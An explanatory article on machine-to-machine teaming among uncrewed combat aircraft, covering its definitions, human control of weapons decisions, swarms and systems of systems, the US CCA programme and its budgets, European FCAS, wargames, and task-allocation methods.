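# Machine-to-machine teaming in air power

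## What is machine-to-machine teaming, and how does it differ from human-machine teaming?

In machine-to-machine teaming, uncrewed aircraft coordinate their roles and actions among themselves. They share sensor data, divide up tasks, and change that division when equipment fails or an opponent does something new. A person still gives the group its mission but no longer tells each aircraft when to turn or which part of the patrol area to watch.

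Human-machine teaming is the older and much better documented idea. A person and one or more machines share a task, and the person directs or approves what the machines do. The usual example in air power is the "loyal wingman". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes this as a human pilot assigning tasks to a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft, which fly ahead of the crewed one to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, for jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside crewed fighters, developed around the same concept.

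Remote control is different again. A pilot sits in a ground station and flies the aircraft over a radio link. The definition of a remotely piloted aircraft in JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm* (2022) even turns on the pilot, who must have the same standard of training as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. (JAPCC is the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Kalkar, Germany, which works on air-power questions for NATO.)

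### Two kinds of link

Any group of uncrewed aircraft under a commander can have two kinds of link. One connects the commander to the group and carries orders, approvals and status reports. The other connects the aircraft to one another and carries detections, positions and claims on tasks. An air force can strengthen either kind without changing the other, though people often confuse them because "more autonomous" sounds like it describes a single quality.

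Anderson (2025), a US Air Force colonel at JAPCC, imagines a reconnaissance drone that finds a target inside heavily defended airspace in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*. The drone notifies the pilot of a crewed fighter, who sends a new task to a nearby CCA, perhaps to attack the target or suppress the air defences around it. Both machines might be highly autonomous, but they aren't teaming with each other because the pilot receives the information and assigns the task. If the drone instead sent the target directly to the CCAs in the area, and they settled which of them would go, that would be machine-to-machine teaming. The pilot might see nearly the same display in both cases and hold the same authority over weapons.

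Engineers distinguish *flight autonomy*, the software that keeps an aircraft flying safely and follows commanded manoeuvres, from *mission autonomy*, the software that decides where the aircraft goes and what it does to carry out a mission. An aircraft can have both and still operate alone. A team also needs *task allocation*, the process of deciding which aircraft does which task. In a machine team, the aircraft do at least part of this themselves.

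Drawing on research on human organisations, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, define a team as a group whose members share at least one goal, depend on one another's work and hold distinct roles. They contrast an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot treats the autopilot as part of the controls because it performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas relying on the wingman means giving up control in the belief that it will be there when needed. Much of their review is therefore about psychology, such as how a person comes to trust a partner or read its intentions. Most of this doesn't apply between two machines. Machines in a team still share a goal, hold distinct roles, depend on one another and communicate to coordinate their work, but engineers have to specify all of this because the aircraft lack the habits that human wingmen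 learn in training.

### Who decides what

Three questions separate the arrangements.

| | Remote control | Human-machine teaming | Machine-to-machine teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | A person | A person | A person |
| Who assigns the roles? | A person, aircraft by aircraft | A person, who directs the machines or approves what they propose | The aircraft, within limits that a person set |
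| Who authorises weapons? | A person | A person, in most published concepts | Left open by the arrangement itself; a person, in most published concepts |

The defining difference is in the middle row.

The top row, which looks the same all the way across, leaves out a step. A commander's goal is something like "keep this coast under watch", which software can't work on directly. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army's research journal, describes how developers translate the goal of the whole system into functions that each machine optimises. The article calls the human's and machine's goals "aligned" rather than the more usual "shared" because the human's are largely qualitative and the machine's are necessarily quantitative. A commander of a machine team therefore depends on developers having done that translation well, possibly years earlier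 and elsewhere.

Military writers describe human control over weapons in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine can't act without their approval, *on the loop* when they supervise and can intervene but needn't approve each action, and *out of the loop* when they can't intervene in time. These terms work best when applied to one decision at a time, so the claim that an aircraft "has a human on the loop" isn't very informative unless the reader knows which decision it refers to. Anderson reports that most of the literature on autonomous collaborative platforms (his wider term for aircraft of the CCA type) describes aircraft that make non-lethal mission decisions while a "human on the loop" authorizes any attack. Under the strict definitions above, that person is on the loop for the flying and searching but *in* the loop for the attack.

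### Four aircraft on patrol

Suppose that four uncrewed aircraft watch a 200-kilometre stretch of coast with their radars, each flying back and forth over a 50-kilometre sector. The radar on the second aircraft fails. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that an aircraft takes proportionately longer to cover a longer sector.)

Under **remote control**, four pilots sit in ground stations. The pilot of the second aircraft sees the radar picture disappear and tells the mission commander. The commander looks at the map and asks the pilots of the first and third aircraft to extend their sectors by 25 kilometres each. Because people notice the fault and reassign the gap themselves, they see everything that happens, but every aircraft needs its own pilot and a working radio link.

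In **human-machine teaming**, one pilot in a crewed fighter might direct all four aircraft. Software on the second aircraft detects the fault and sends the pilot an alert, perhaps with a suggested fix. The pilot reads it, tells the first and third aircraft to extend their sectors, and sends the second one home. The aircraft fly the new routes themselves, but the pilot has to decide on the changes, and may well have to do so while defending against a threat.

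In **machine-to-machine teaming**, the second aircraft sends the fault report to the other three. If the failure has also knocked out its radio, the others stop receiving its regular messages and, after a set delay, count it as lost. The three aircraft with working radars then divide the coast again. They could do this in more than one way:

- They could take equal thirds of about 67 kilometres each. Every point on the coast then waits about a third longer between radar passes.
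- The two neighbours could split the gap and fly 75 kilometres each, while the fourth aircraft carries on as before. Points in the two stretched sectors then wait half as long again, and points in the fourth sector wait no longer than they did.

If the developers' function penalises the longest wait anywhere on the coast, the aircraft will divide the coast into equal thirds. If it penalises changes of route, they will probably let the neighbours split the gap. The second aircraft may still be useful, since it has fuel and perhaps a radio and weapons, and the others could keep it as a relay.

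The system's designers choose what the human sees. The display might propose the new sectors and allow a few seconds to veto them, or it might simply show the new sectors with a line of text about the failed radar. A poor display could show the coast as fully covered, which would be true but misleading, because the aircraft now look at each point less often. If there is a naval base in the second sector, the commander would probably never have accepted less frequent surveillance of it, but the calculation does not include that preference unless someone gave the base extra weight beforehand. The person can shape the kind of answer the aircraft reach by setting priorities and limits, but has to do most of this before the radar fails.

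*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* describes a close parallel to the Australian article, in which a group of drones maps a large area. If each drone maps only its own segment, the loss of one leaves a hole in the map. If the group is "self-healing", the remaining drones also map the missing segment. The paper treats the drones without self-healing as a collection of individual agents and the self-healing group as closer to a single collective agent. That is a reasonable way to mark when several autonomous aircraft become a machine team, although real aircraft will often be able to hand over some tasks and not others.

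### Teams and swarms

A swarm, in the more useful sense of the word, consists of many, usually similar, machines whose group behaviour arises from local rules, such as "keep this distance from your nearest neighbours". Newspapers tend to use the word more loosely, for any group of drones. A team may be a few machines with different roles, for example one carrying a radar, another a jammer and another missiles.

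*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* distinguishes swarms from teams in roughly this way, although its teams include humans. It describes a swarm as containing one type of machine, while a human-machine team can mix several. A swarm's overall behaviour emerges from local interactions without being stated explicitly, and its individual robots probably couldn't do the job alone. Team members can each operate independently, but the team can't fully reach its goal when one of them is missing. Swarms are therefore generally more robust and easier to scale up. For example, losing five drones barely affects a swarm of two hundred, but a team of four can no longer jam if it loses its only jammer.

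JAPCC takes a different approach to the word "swarm" and reaches a different definition. As of July 2022, JAPCC wrote, the term had no official definition, and NATO's uncrewed-aircraft community had struggled to define it because different communities used it differently. A developer cares about how the machines coordinate, but a defender on the ground can't see that and has to deal with many objects that seem to be moving together. The article therefore proposes a definition based only on what an observer can see, in which a swarm is a formation of multiple entities that displays coordinated behaviour towards an objective. Two entities are enough, and they needn't be identical. The definition deliberately leaves out how they coordinate, so that sub-categories such as "autonomous swarm" can cover it later. The Brookings *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is similarly broad, describing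 a "robotic swarm system" as robots that coordinate their actions towards a goal.

The four patrol aircraft are a swarm by either definition. Those definitions suit an air-defence crew assessing a threat, but the narrower sense is more useful for understanding how the aircraft divide their work or what happens when one drops out. The patrol is a borderline case in that sense, because its aircraft are identical, like a swarm's, but few enough to negotiate explicit sectors.

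### Systems of systems

Official and industry texts also describe future air forces as a "system of systems". The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* defines the term loosely, as independent and useful systems combined into a larger one that delivers unique capabilities.

The stricter version comes from Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, pointed out that on ordinary definitions a personal computer would qualify, because its disk drive and monitor are systems too. He proposed two criteria, and a system of systems has to meet both:

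- *Operational independence*: if someone takes the whole apart, each component can still do something useful for its owners.
- *Managerial independence*: the components really do operate independently. Their owners acquire them separately and keep running them, at least partly, for their own purposes.

An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command posts is a system of systems if those parts can and do work on their own. Size, complexity and the distance between parts don't matter. Even an intricate missile is a single system, because its motor has no use apart from its body and sensor. Maier adds that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because its independent components duplicate one another's abilities. This duplication provides fallbacks, which in an air-defence network extend down to a single gunner with binoculars.

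Maier then sorted systems of systems by who controls them, and engineers working on US defence programmes later added a class. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) found that many defence cases resembled Maier's "directed" class except that the component systems kept their autonomy, and resembled his "collaborative" class except that the whole had its own management, objectives and funding. They called the new class "acknowledged". The full set now runs:

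- **Directed.** A central manager builds and runs the whole for specific purposes. The components could work alone but normally serve those purposes.
- **Acknowledged.** The whole has recognised objectives, a manager and resources, but the component systems keep their own owners, budgets and development plans.
- **Collaborative.** A central body may exist, but it can't compel anyone, and the components cooperate more or less voluntarily. Maier's example is the Internet.
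- **Virtual.** There is no central authority and no agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies.

The patrol of four arguably isn't a system of systems. Each aircraft could do something useful alone, but one air force bought them together, one squadron flies them, and nobody runs the second aircraft for a separate purpose. The patrol therefore lacks managerial independence and is a single system with complicated parts. JAPCC says that a swarm can be considered a system of systems, but this is true only in the loose sense of the term. A swarm whose members couldn't do anything useful alone also fails Maier's operational test.

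The larger force around the patrol does qualify as a system of systems. It consists of crewed fighters, uncrewed aircraft from several makers, tankers, radar aircraft and command posts on the ground. For a single country, "acknowledged" is probably the best fit, since someone is responsible for the combined capability while each component keeps its own programme and budget. In the air it behaves more like a directed system, because a military commander can order any part of it to act against that part's own interest. Maier classed integrated air defence as directed partly for this reason, even though separate programme offices bought the components. His 1998 classification had no "acknowledged" class.

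Coalition systems tend to be more collaborative and less directed. Maier warned that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will assume cooperation across administrative boundaries "that will not reliably occur in practice." A multinational fighter programme could make this mistake if it expects every partner's drones to take tasks from every other partner's drones.

"Collaborative" in Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) means that the aircraft works alongside other aircraft. The term is unrelated to Maier's collaborative class, and a CCA has no freedom to decline to take part. Maier's classes describe who owns and governs the components, whereas machine-to-machine teaming describes how the aircraft coordinate in flight. A strictly directed force could therefore contain aircraft that settle every task among themselves.

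### What the official texts define

Most official and semi-official writing defines human-machine teaming and says little about machine-to-machine teaming. The British Ministry of Defence's concept note *JCN 1/18* (2018) focuses on human-machine teaming and looks at how the forces might use remote and automated systems out to 2035. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), an academic survey, lists related concepts such as human-machine interaction, human-machine symbiosis and human-autonomy teaming, and nearly all of them begin with the word "human". Even for human-machine teaming, researchers have proposed many definitions but agreed on none, according to *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*.

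Coordination among machines is less clearly defined. Nurkin and Siegel note that the big next-generation fighter efforts (British-Italian-Japanese, American, and Franco-German-Spanish) involve system-of-systems concepts that stress both human-machine teaming and "machine-machine teaming". But the definition they give is for human-machine teaming, with four elements: humans, machines, interactions and interfaces. A "machine" can be anything from an algorithm to an entire drone swarm, so all the coordination within a swarm falls under that one element.

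An earlier paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, uses a similar term differently. In *Manned-Unmanned Aircraft Teaming*, Birkey, Deptula and Stutzriem (2018) use "machine-to-machine" partnering to mean groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together at machine speed. Most writers would now call that human-machine teaming. When the phrase appears in a policy paper or company brochure, readers should check whether the aircraft pass tasks to one another or a pilot assigns them.

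### Without direct control, but with a commander

In the published concepts, "without direct human control" nearly always means that a human still directs the group but doesn't control each aircraft. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) finds that developers of most collaborative combat aircraft generally don't intend to send them out alone, and want them capable enough to act as subordinate wingmen under a human who directs the whole wing. JAPCC similarly expects a human to operate a swarm as a whole, and says the technology may not allow control of individual members.

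How much the person commands varies widely, though. Anderson describes a spectrum from a wingman working closely with another fighter to a fully autonomous platform that receives infrequent mission updates from a human. There is a human commander at both ends, but at the autonomous end, that commander may learn of the failed radar, and of what the other aircraft did about it, only at the next update.

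Faster combat also creates some pressure towards that end. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that it may lead people to see the human as a bottleneck in decisions and engagements, which cuts against demands for tight human-machine teaming. Letting the aircraft reassign a patrol sector among themselves relieves part of the bottleneck at fairly low risk. Letting them authorise an attack would relieve more of it, but an air force can refuse that while accepting everything else in this kind of teaming.

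## Why do air forces want aircraft that coordinate with one another?

Air forces give four reasons: they want more aircraft for their money, they want one pilot to manage several of them, they expect an enemy to jam the links to distant commanders, and they think that people passing messages will be too slow. Wanting more aircraft is a reason for machine-to-machine teaming only because an air force that bought a thousand cheap drones wouldn't have a spare pilot for each one.

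### More aircraft for the money

The US Air Force is short of both fighters and pilots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), the service had 1,098 fighters in May 2026, when the law required 1,145 and the service wanted 1,558 by 2035. In fiscal 2024 it was 1,900 pilots short of the 19,136 it said it needed.

Distance makes the shortage worse. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, points out in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022) that a jet needs about an hour to reach the area around Taiwan from Kadena in Japan, and four hours from Guam. Suppose a commander wants four aircraft on patrol at all times, and each can patrol for two hours and then needs four hours on the ground. Counting the flights out and back, an aircraft from Kadena patrols for two hours in every eight, and one from Guam for two hours in every fourteen.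 The commander therefore needs 16 aircraft at Kadena or 28 at Guam, even if each has a better radar.

Penney also expects commanders to risk uncrewed aircraft more freely, for instance as "missile sinks" that draw enemy fire. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, made a similar point in 2023, saying that with enough targets in the air, an adversary has to decide which ones to fire missiles at (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

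All this depends on the price. The Air Force wants a CCA to cost about a third as much as an F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimates that the $996.5 million requested for fiscal 2027 would buy around 40 if each cost under $25 million. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026), Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, estimated about 30, or $33 million each. The Department of the Air Force's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* includes $3.0 billion for 24 F-15EX fighters, or $125 million each. These are crude averages, and first batches tend to be expensive, but they suggest that one F-15EX costs as much as four or five CCAs. Penney cites industry studies that pair six or seven CCAs with each piloted aircraft. At these prices,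 the drones would together cost more than the F-15EX leading them.

A drone that is cheaper to buy than a fighter can still cost more per flight. A $25 million drone that an enemy shoots down on its tenth flight costs $2.5 million per flight. A $125 million fighter that survives a hundred flights costs half that, though its eventual loss may kill a pilot.

Range is another problem. In May 2025 General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, published a chart that gave the first two CCA types a combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles. Taiwan is roughly 1,500 nautical miles from Guam. Unless their real radius is far above the published minimum, CCAs on Guam will need tankers. Without tankers, they will need bases much closer to China's missiles. The Air Force's answer is to spread its aircraft over many small sites, an approach the Congressional Research Service links to the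 CCA. Each site will need fuel, weapons and mechanics.

### One pilot, many aircraft

Taking the pilot out of an aircraft doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people needed to operate it. Keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on watch around the clock takes about 200 people, according to an Air & Space Forces Magazine article proposing levels of autonomy for military aircraft. The magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the US Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, wanted a pilot to command a fleet of small drones instead of flying just one.

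Researchers who study human-robot interaction have a formula for how far this can go. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed it in the early 2000s and called the result *fan-out*:

**machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

*Interaction time* is how long the operator must attend to a machine before it can run alone. *Neglect time* is how long it then performs acceptably without attention. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other machines the operator can attend to in the meantime, and adding 1 for the first machine gives the total. If a drone needs 20 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 60, the operator can attend to three others in that time, so one person can operate four. If it needs 10 seconds and runs alone for only 10, one person can operate two.

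Suppose instead that the pilot takes 30 seconds to give a group of four drones a joint task, and that the drones then divide the work themselves and need nothing for 60 seconds. The formula now gives three groups, so the pilot is running twelve aircraft. With eight drones in each group, the total would be twenty-four.

A larger group of aircraft normally needs more of a pilot's attention. If each aircraft runs into a problem every ten minutes, a group of eight produces one every 75 seconds. If the aircraft settle nine in ten of these problems among themselves, the pilot has to handle one every twelve and a half minutes. Machine-to-machine teaming therefore matters to workload because a pilot can direct the group as a single unit only while its members resolve most problems without the pilot.

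The formula also leaves out delays. Two machines may need help at the same moment, so one has to wait, and the operator needs time to remember what each was doing. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added these waiting times, which lowers the number of machines one operator can be expected to control. Neglect time also varies, and gets shorter once shooting starts.

For air combat, the formula's most important assumption is that the operator has nothing else to do. In the 60-and-20 example, each drone needs 20 seconds of attention out of every 80. A fighter pilot who can spare only half of each 80 seconds can manage two drones, not four. To manage six, the same pilot would need each drone to run unattended for 220 seconds, during which a fast jet covers more than 60 kilometres. Designers have faced this limit before. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming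 Operations* (Penney, 2022) reports that the F-4's makers added a second cockpit because they were so worried about one pilot handling both the aircraft and its radar.

Controlling aircraft as a group doesn't make it easier to approve attacks. If a pilot needs 20 seconds to check each proposed attack, the group can make at most three attacks a minute, however well the aircraft coordinate.

### Jammed links and slow messages

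A remotely piloted aircraft depends on a long radio link, usually through a satellite. When the link fails, the aircraft will "go stupid", as Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it, and fly a triangular pattern until fuel runs low, then go home. An enemy can therefore remove the aircraft from the battle by jamming the link.

Aircraft flying near one another can communicate by radio more easily than they can with a distant commander, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. An aircraft 20 kilometres from a transmitter receives a hundred times as much power as it would at 200 kilometres, so a jammer needs more power to block the signal. A group might therefore lose contact with its commander and still be able to divide up its tasks.

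This is a good argument for autonomy, but only a moderate one for teaming. A drone that works entirely alone needs no link, whereas a team that loses its internal links may have two aircraft chasing the same target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that a "fleet of autonomous single things" would fail and that military autonomy has to connect to a wider network. If he is right, air forces can't escape the data-link problem by adding autonomy, but they can shorten the links and prepare the aircraft to lose them.

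One reason is speed. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres per second close the gap by 600 metres every second. If a pilot takes 30 seconds to read a drone's report, pick another drone and send it an order, the opponents come 18 kilometres closer. Two drones with a working link could agree which of them should act in a fraction of a second. This saves time only in the steps before somebody has to approve a shot, and it matters much less on a long patrol, where half a minute rarely affects the outcome.

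### From kill chains to kill webs

These arguments shaped American research well before the CCA programme. In the mid-2010s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation. It studied how to spread the functions of a modern fighter's radar, jammer and missiles across many crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and the software needed to connect machines not designed to work together.

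DARPA's Strategic Technology Office broadened the idea in 2017 under the name *mosaic warfare*. Unlike a jigsaw puzzle, a mosaic still shows its picture when a tile is missing, and the artist can reuse its tiles in another picture. Commanders would similarly assemble a force from whatever aircraft, ships and sensors they had that day.

The related term *kill web* is a play on "kill chain", the sequence of finding a target, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking and checking the result. If one sensor serves one shooter, breaking any link stops the attack. In a kill web, several sensors can pass a target to several shooters, so the attack can continue by another path if one link breaks. Tim Grayson, who had run the DARPA office, described to Penney how drones might take off under one controller, then form a new team under another controller later in the same fight.

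Take a counter-air mission, meaning one against enemy aircraft. A pilot leads six drones. Two carry radars, two carry jammers and two carry missiles.

1. The pilot marks an area that hostile fighters mustn't enter, and keeps the decision to fire.
2. One radar drone starts transmitting. The others stay silent, because a radar gives away the position of whatever carries it.
3. The radar drone detects a hostile fighter and sends its position to the group. The second radar drone moves out to one side, ready to take over.
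4. A jammer flies to where it can blind the fighter's radar on the side from which the missile carriers will approach. It waits before transmitting, since early jamming would warn the enemy.
5. The missile carriers compare their positions, fuel and weapons, and one of them claims the target. The pilot sees the proposed attack and approves it.
6. The carrier fires without ever switching on a radar. The radar drone sends course corrections to the missile until the missile's own seeker finds the target.

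If the enemy shoots down the first radar drone between steps 3 and 6, the second one starts transmitting and the attack goes on.

Having spare drones matters more than splitting the jobs among them. Suppose each aircraft has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to do its job. A single fighter doing all three jobs then succeeds 80% of the time. Three specialised drones without spares succeed only if all three survive, which happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so splitting the jobs without adding spares lowers the chance of success. With two drones per job, each pair has a 96% chance that at least one survives, and all three jobs get done 88% of the time.

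At $25 million each, those six drones cost a little more than one F-15EX and are more likely to succeed (88% against 80%). At $33 million each, they cost as much as 1.6 F-15EXs, and the advantage has probably gone, because two F-15EXs would succeed 96% of the time. This simple calculation assumes that losses are independent and links never fail, and it leaves out the value of the pilot's life. But it suggests that the case for a kill web depends as much on the price of the drones as on the software.

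### What the US Air Force is buying

This thinking has led the US Air Force to order aircraft under its CCA programme. In 2024 it chose designs from General Atomics and Anduril for the first round, Increment 1. General Atomics' FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's FQ-44 in October 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. One of the General Atomics aircraft crashed in 2026 and flying stopped for a time, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026), but in June the Air Force ordered both types into production, four months early.

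The US Air Force won't reveal the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each company will build. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports a plan for more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and a long-term goal of roughly 1,000. The larger number is less firm, because it began as a planning assumption of two CCAs for each advanced fighter, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, relaying Defense News, mentions 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, which would mean adding about 350 in roughly two years.

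| Fiscal 2027 request for the CCA | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying aircraft | 996.5 |
| Advance purchases for fiscal 2028 | 150 |
| Research and development | 1,431 |
| Official programme total | 2,578.8 |

The total comes from the Department of War's *FY2027 Weapons*, which lists $900.5 million for the year before. The rows above the total add up to slightly less because the budget books differ. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) gives a lower total of $2.37 billion, mostly because it leaves out the advance purchases.

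The Air Force is holding a separate competition for the software. Six companies may bid over six years, and Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI have started the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027 and will rely on government interface standards to move software between aircraft. According to Military Times, it will pay the full licence fee only if the product gives pilots something they can use in combat.

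None of this requires machine-to-machine teaming, since the Air Force could use all 150 aircraft with a pilot assigning every task. In the force plan that the Congressional Research Service examined, CCAs supplement crewed fighters rather than replace them, and both the House bill and the Senate committee's version would exclude them from the legal fighter count. But Wilsbach told senators in 2025 that CCAs would have their own squadrons, according to a news digest from AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society. Separate squadrons would leave more room for aircraft that aren't tied to one pilot.

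### Remote carriers and the combat cloud

France, Germany and Spain began their Future Combat Air System with much the same idea. They planned a new crewed fighter, uncrewed *remote carriers* to fly with it, and a *combat cloud* (a network for sharing data among aircraft, ships, satellites and ground stations). Some remote carriers would be small enough for a transport aircraft to release in flight, and others would be closer in size to a CCA.

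The American and European approaches differ mostly in the order of work. The US Air Force is buying drones to fly with fighters it already has, and expects a new fighter, the F-47, to join them later. The Europeans designed the fighter, the drones and the network as one system for about 2040. This gave them a chance to make the parts work together, but it also made every part depend on a single political agreement. The project stalled in June 2026, after Dassault Aviation and Airbus had quarrelled for years over control of the fighter.

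The remote carriers and the cloud don't strictly need that fighter. Airbus led both as separate parts of the programme, and in 2025 it had already joined the American firm Kratos to offer Germany the Valkyrie drone with an Airbus mission system. The common design would be hard to save. If France and Germany build drones under separate national programmes, those drones can trade tasks only if both governments keep agreeing on message formats, security rules and who may command whose aircraft. The Netherlands took a different route, signing a letter of intent in October 2025 to join the American programme. According to Military Times, it is funding two of the Increment 1 aircraft.

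### What the wargames add

Such teams have not yet fought a war, so think tanks have studied them in wargames. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes games at CSBA that compared a conventional American force with a mosaic one. Players with the mosaic force had many smaller units and a planning tool that suggested how to combine them. The study concluded that these players could take more actions at once and confuse the opponent more. DARPA sponsored the work, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that came up with mosaic warfare.

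The Mitchell Institute's game, described in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024), was closer to the CCA. Three teams of military and industry experts planned air operations against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, choosing from imaginary CCAs with different prices and abilities. They tended to send the drones in ahead of the crewed aircraft to find, distract and use up Chinese defences, and to prefer cheaper types in larger numbers. The Air Force may be moving towards the same preference for Increment 2, since Developments Today's *The Air Force is crossing from prototype programs to planned fleet purchases*, again relaying Defense News, says that wargaming favours more aircraft at lower cost.

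Games like these are good at showing how experienced people would use a new tool. One such finding is the idea of using CCAs as the first wave rather than as helpers that stay close to a pilot. But the games can't confirm what a drone costs, how far it flies or whether its software works, because the organisers decide those things beforehand. Results from three teams playing one scenario also can't establish the odds of victory.

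The groups behind the games also have financial ties to the defence industry. The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, whose corporate supporters include aircraft makers, and CSBA takes money from both the Pentagon and defence companies. According to Penney's report, the institute has a policy against promoting particular companies or products, but the institute's declared purpose is to favour air power in general.

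### Officers who want a human in the team

Some of the sharpest doubts about the programme come from its supporters. In 2022 Penney warned that the Air Force was retiring aircraft on the promise of technology unproven in combat. She quoted an Air Force operator who thought that, as something to take to war, it was "not much farther along than PowerPoint". Both CCA types have flown since then, but her complaint about priorities is still persuasive. She argued that engineers had worked hard on removing the human from the aircraft and much less on how pilots and drones would work together.

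Senior officers have been unenthusiastic about removing the pilot altogether. Asked in December 2024 about Elon Musk's calls for drones to replace the F-35, Allvin said the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming" and suggested that a fully autonomous force would make war "too easy". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* also quotes Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, commander of the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, who thought complete reliance on robots might be years, decades or even "centuries away". Pilots have an obvious interest in this answer, and the pace of AI progress since 2024 makes "centuries" look like a poor guess. But their point about responsibility doesn't depend on the forecast. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, who commanded an F-35 test squadron, wanted a human to answer for life-and-death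 decisions however capable the aircraft became.

Others doubt that coordination among drones should be the priority. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls visions of autonomous swarms a distraction from the more mundane work of getting useful AI tools into everyday use across the service. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that giving robots the tasks humans do now would save lives but wouldn't transform warfare, and that the large gains will come from teams in which people and machines each do what they do best.

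These objections count against a force of robots with no one in command, but much less against drones that divide up a search or replace a lost jammer by themselves. Jackson himself was excited about a fleet of CCAs flying missions with his F-35, and a pilot leading a fleet would have little time to assign every task.

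## How do uncrewed aircraft divide tasks among themselves?

When a pilot has no time to assign every task, the aircraft need a rule for dividing tasks among themselves. A missile carrier used such a rule to claim the target in the counter-air mission above. Most published work on task allocation concerns rescue drones, delivery drones and ground robots. The usual approach scores every pairing of an aircraft with a task, then looks for the set of pairings with the highest total.

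### Scores and totals

A score might combine how much the task matters, how soon the aircraft can get there, how well its sensor suits the job and how much fuel it would burn. Let c(i, j) be the score when aircraft i does task j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if aircraft i gets that task and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

**maximise the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all aircraft and tasks**

while giving no task to more than one aircraft and no aircraft more tasks than it can handle.

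Suppose that aircraft A, B and C have to share three surveillance tasks, one each, with these invented scores:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| **B** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | 8 | 7 | 6 |

There are six ways to assign the three tasks, one to each aircraft. The best is A-T2, B-T1, C-T3, which totals 24 points. A scores only one point less than it would on its best task, and B is poor at everything except T1. The worst assignment (A-T3, B-T2, C-T1) totals 17.

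Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical, because ten aircraft can be matched to ten tasks in 3.6 million ways, and twenty aircraft to twenty tasks in more than two quintillion. If each aircraft takes one task, the Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, can find the arrangement with the best total much faster. The computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of aircraft, so doubling the team takes about eight times as much.

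Real missions are harder to plan because an aircraft usually performs several tasks in a row, and the score for each depends on where the aircraft has just been. Four aircraft can divide up and order ten targets in just over a billion ways. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best plan quickly as the number of aircraft and targets grows, so practical planners settle for a good plan.

### Who does the calculation?

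| | Central planner on the ground | Leader aircraft | Distributed auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computation** | One large computer compares all the options together | The same calculation, on whatever computer the leader carries | Each aircraft scores only its own options, and the team may miss the best total |
| **Messages** | Reports in and orders out, over long links | Reports in and orders out, over short links | Repeated exchanges between neighbours until the bids stop changing |
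| **If a node is lost** | The planner can replace a lost aircraft, but without the planner nobody gets new tasks | The others must appoint a new leader and bring it up to date | The others bid for the lost aircraft's tasks, once they notice that it has gone |

In the example, a central planner needs six messages (three reports and three orders) and reaches the total of 24. The auction below needs nine broadcasts and reaches only 20. A small team with a reliable link to a good computer therefore has no reason to hold an auction.

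When each aircraft can take several tasks, there are many more possible assignments to compare. Ten tasks, for example, can be combined into 1,023 different sets. A central planner needs either a score for each set or enough information about the aircraft's fuel, sensors and position to calculate the scores itself. In an auction, the aircraft calculates only the few scores it needs and sends one number per task.

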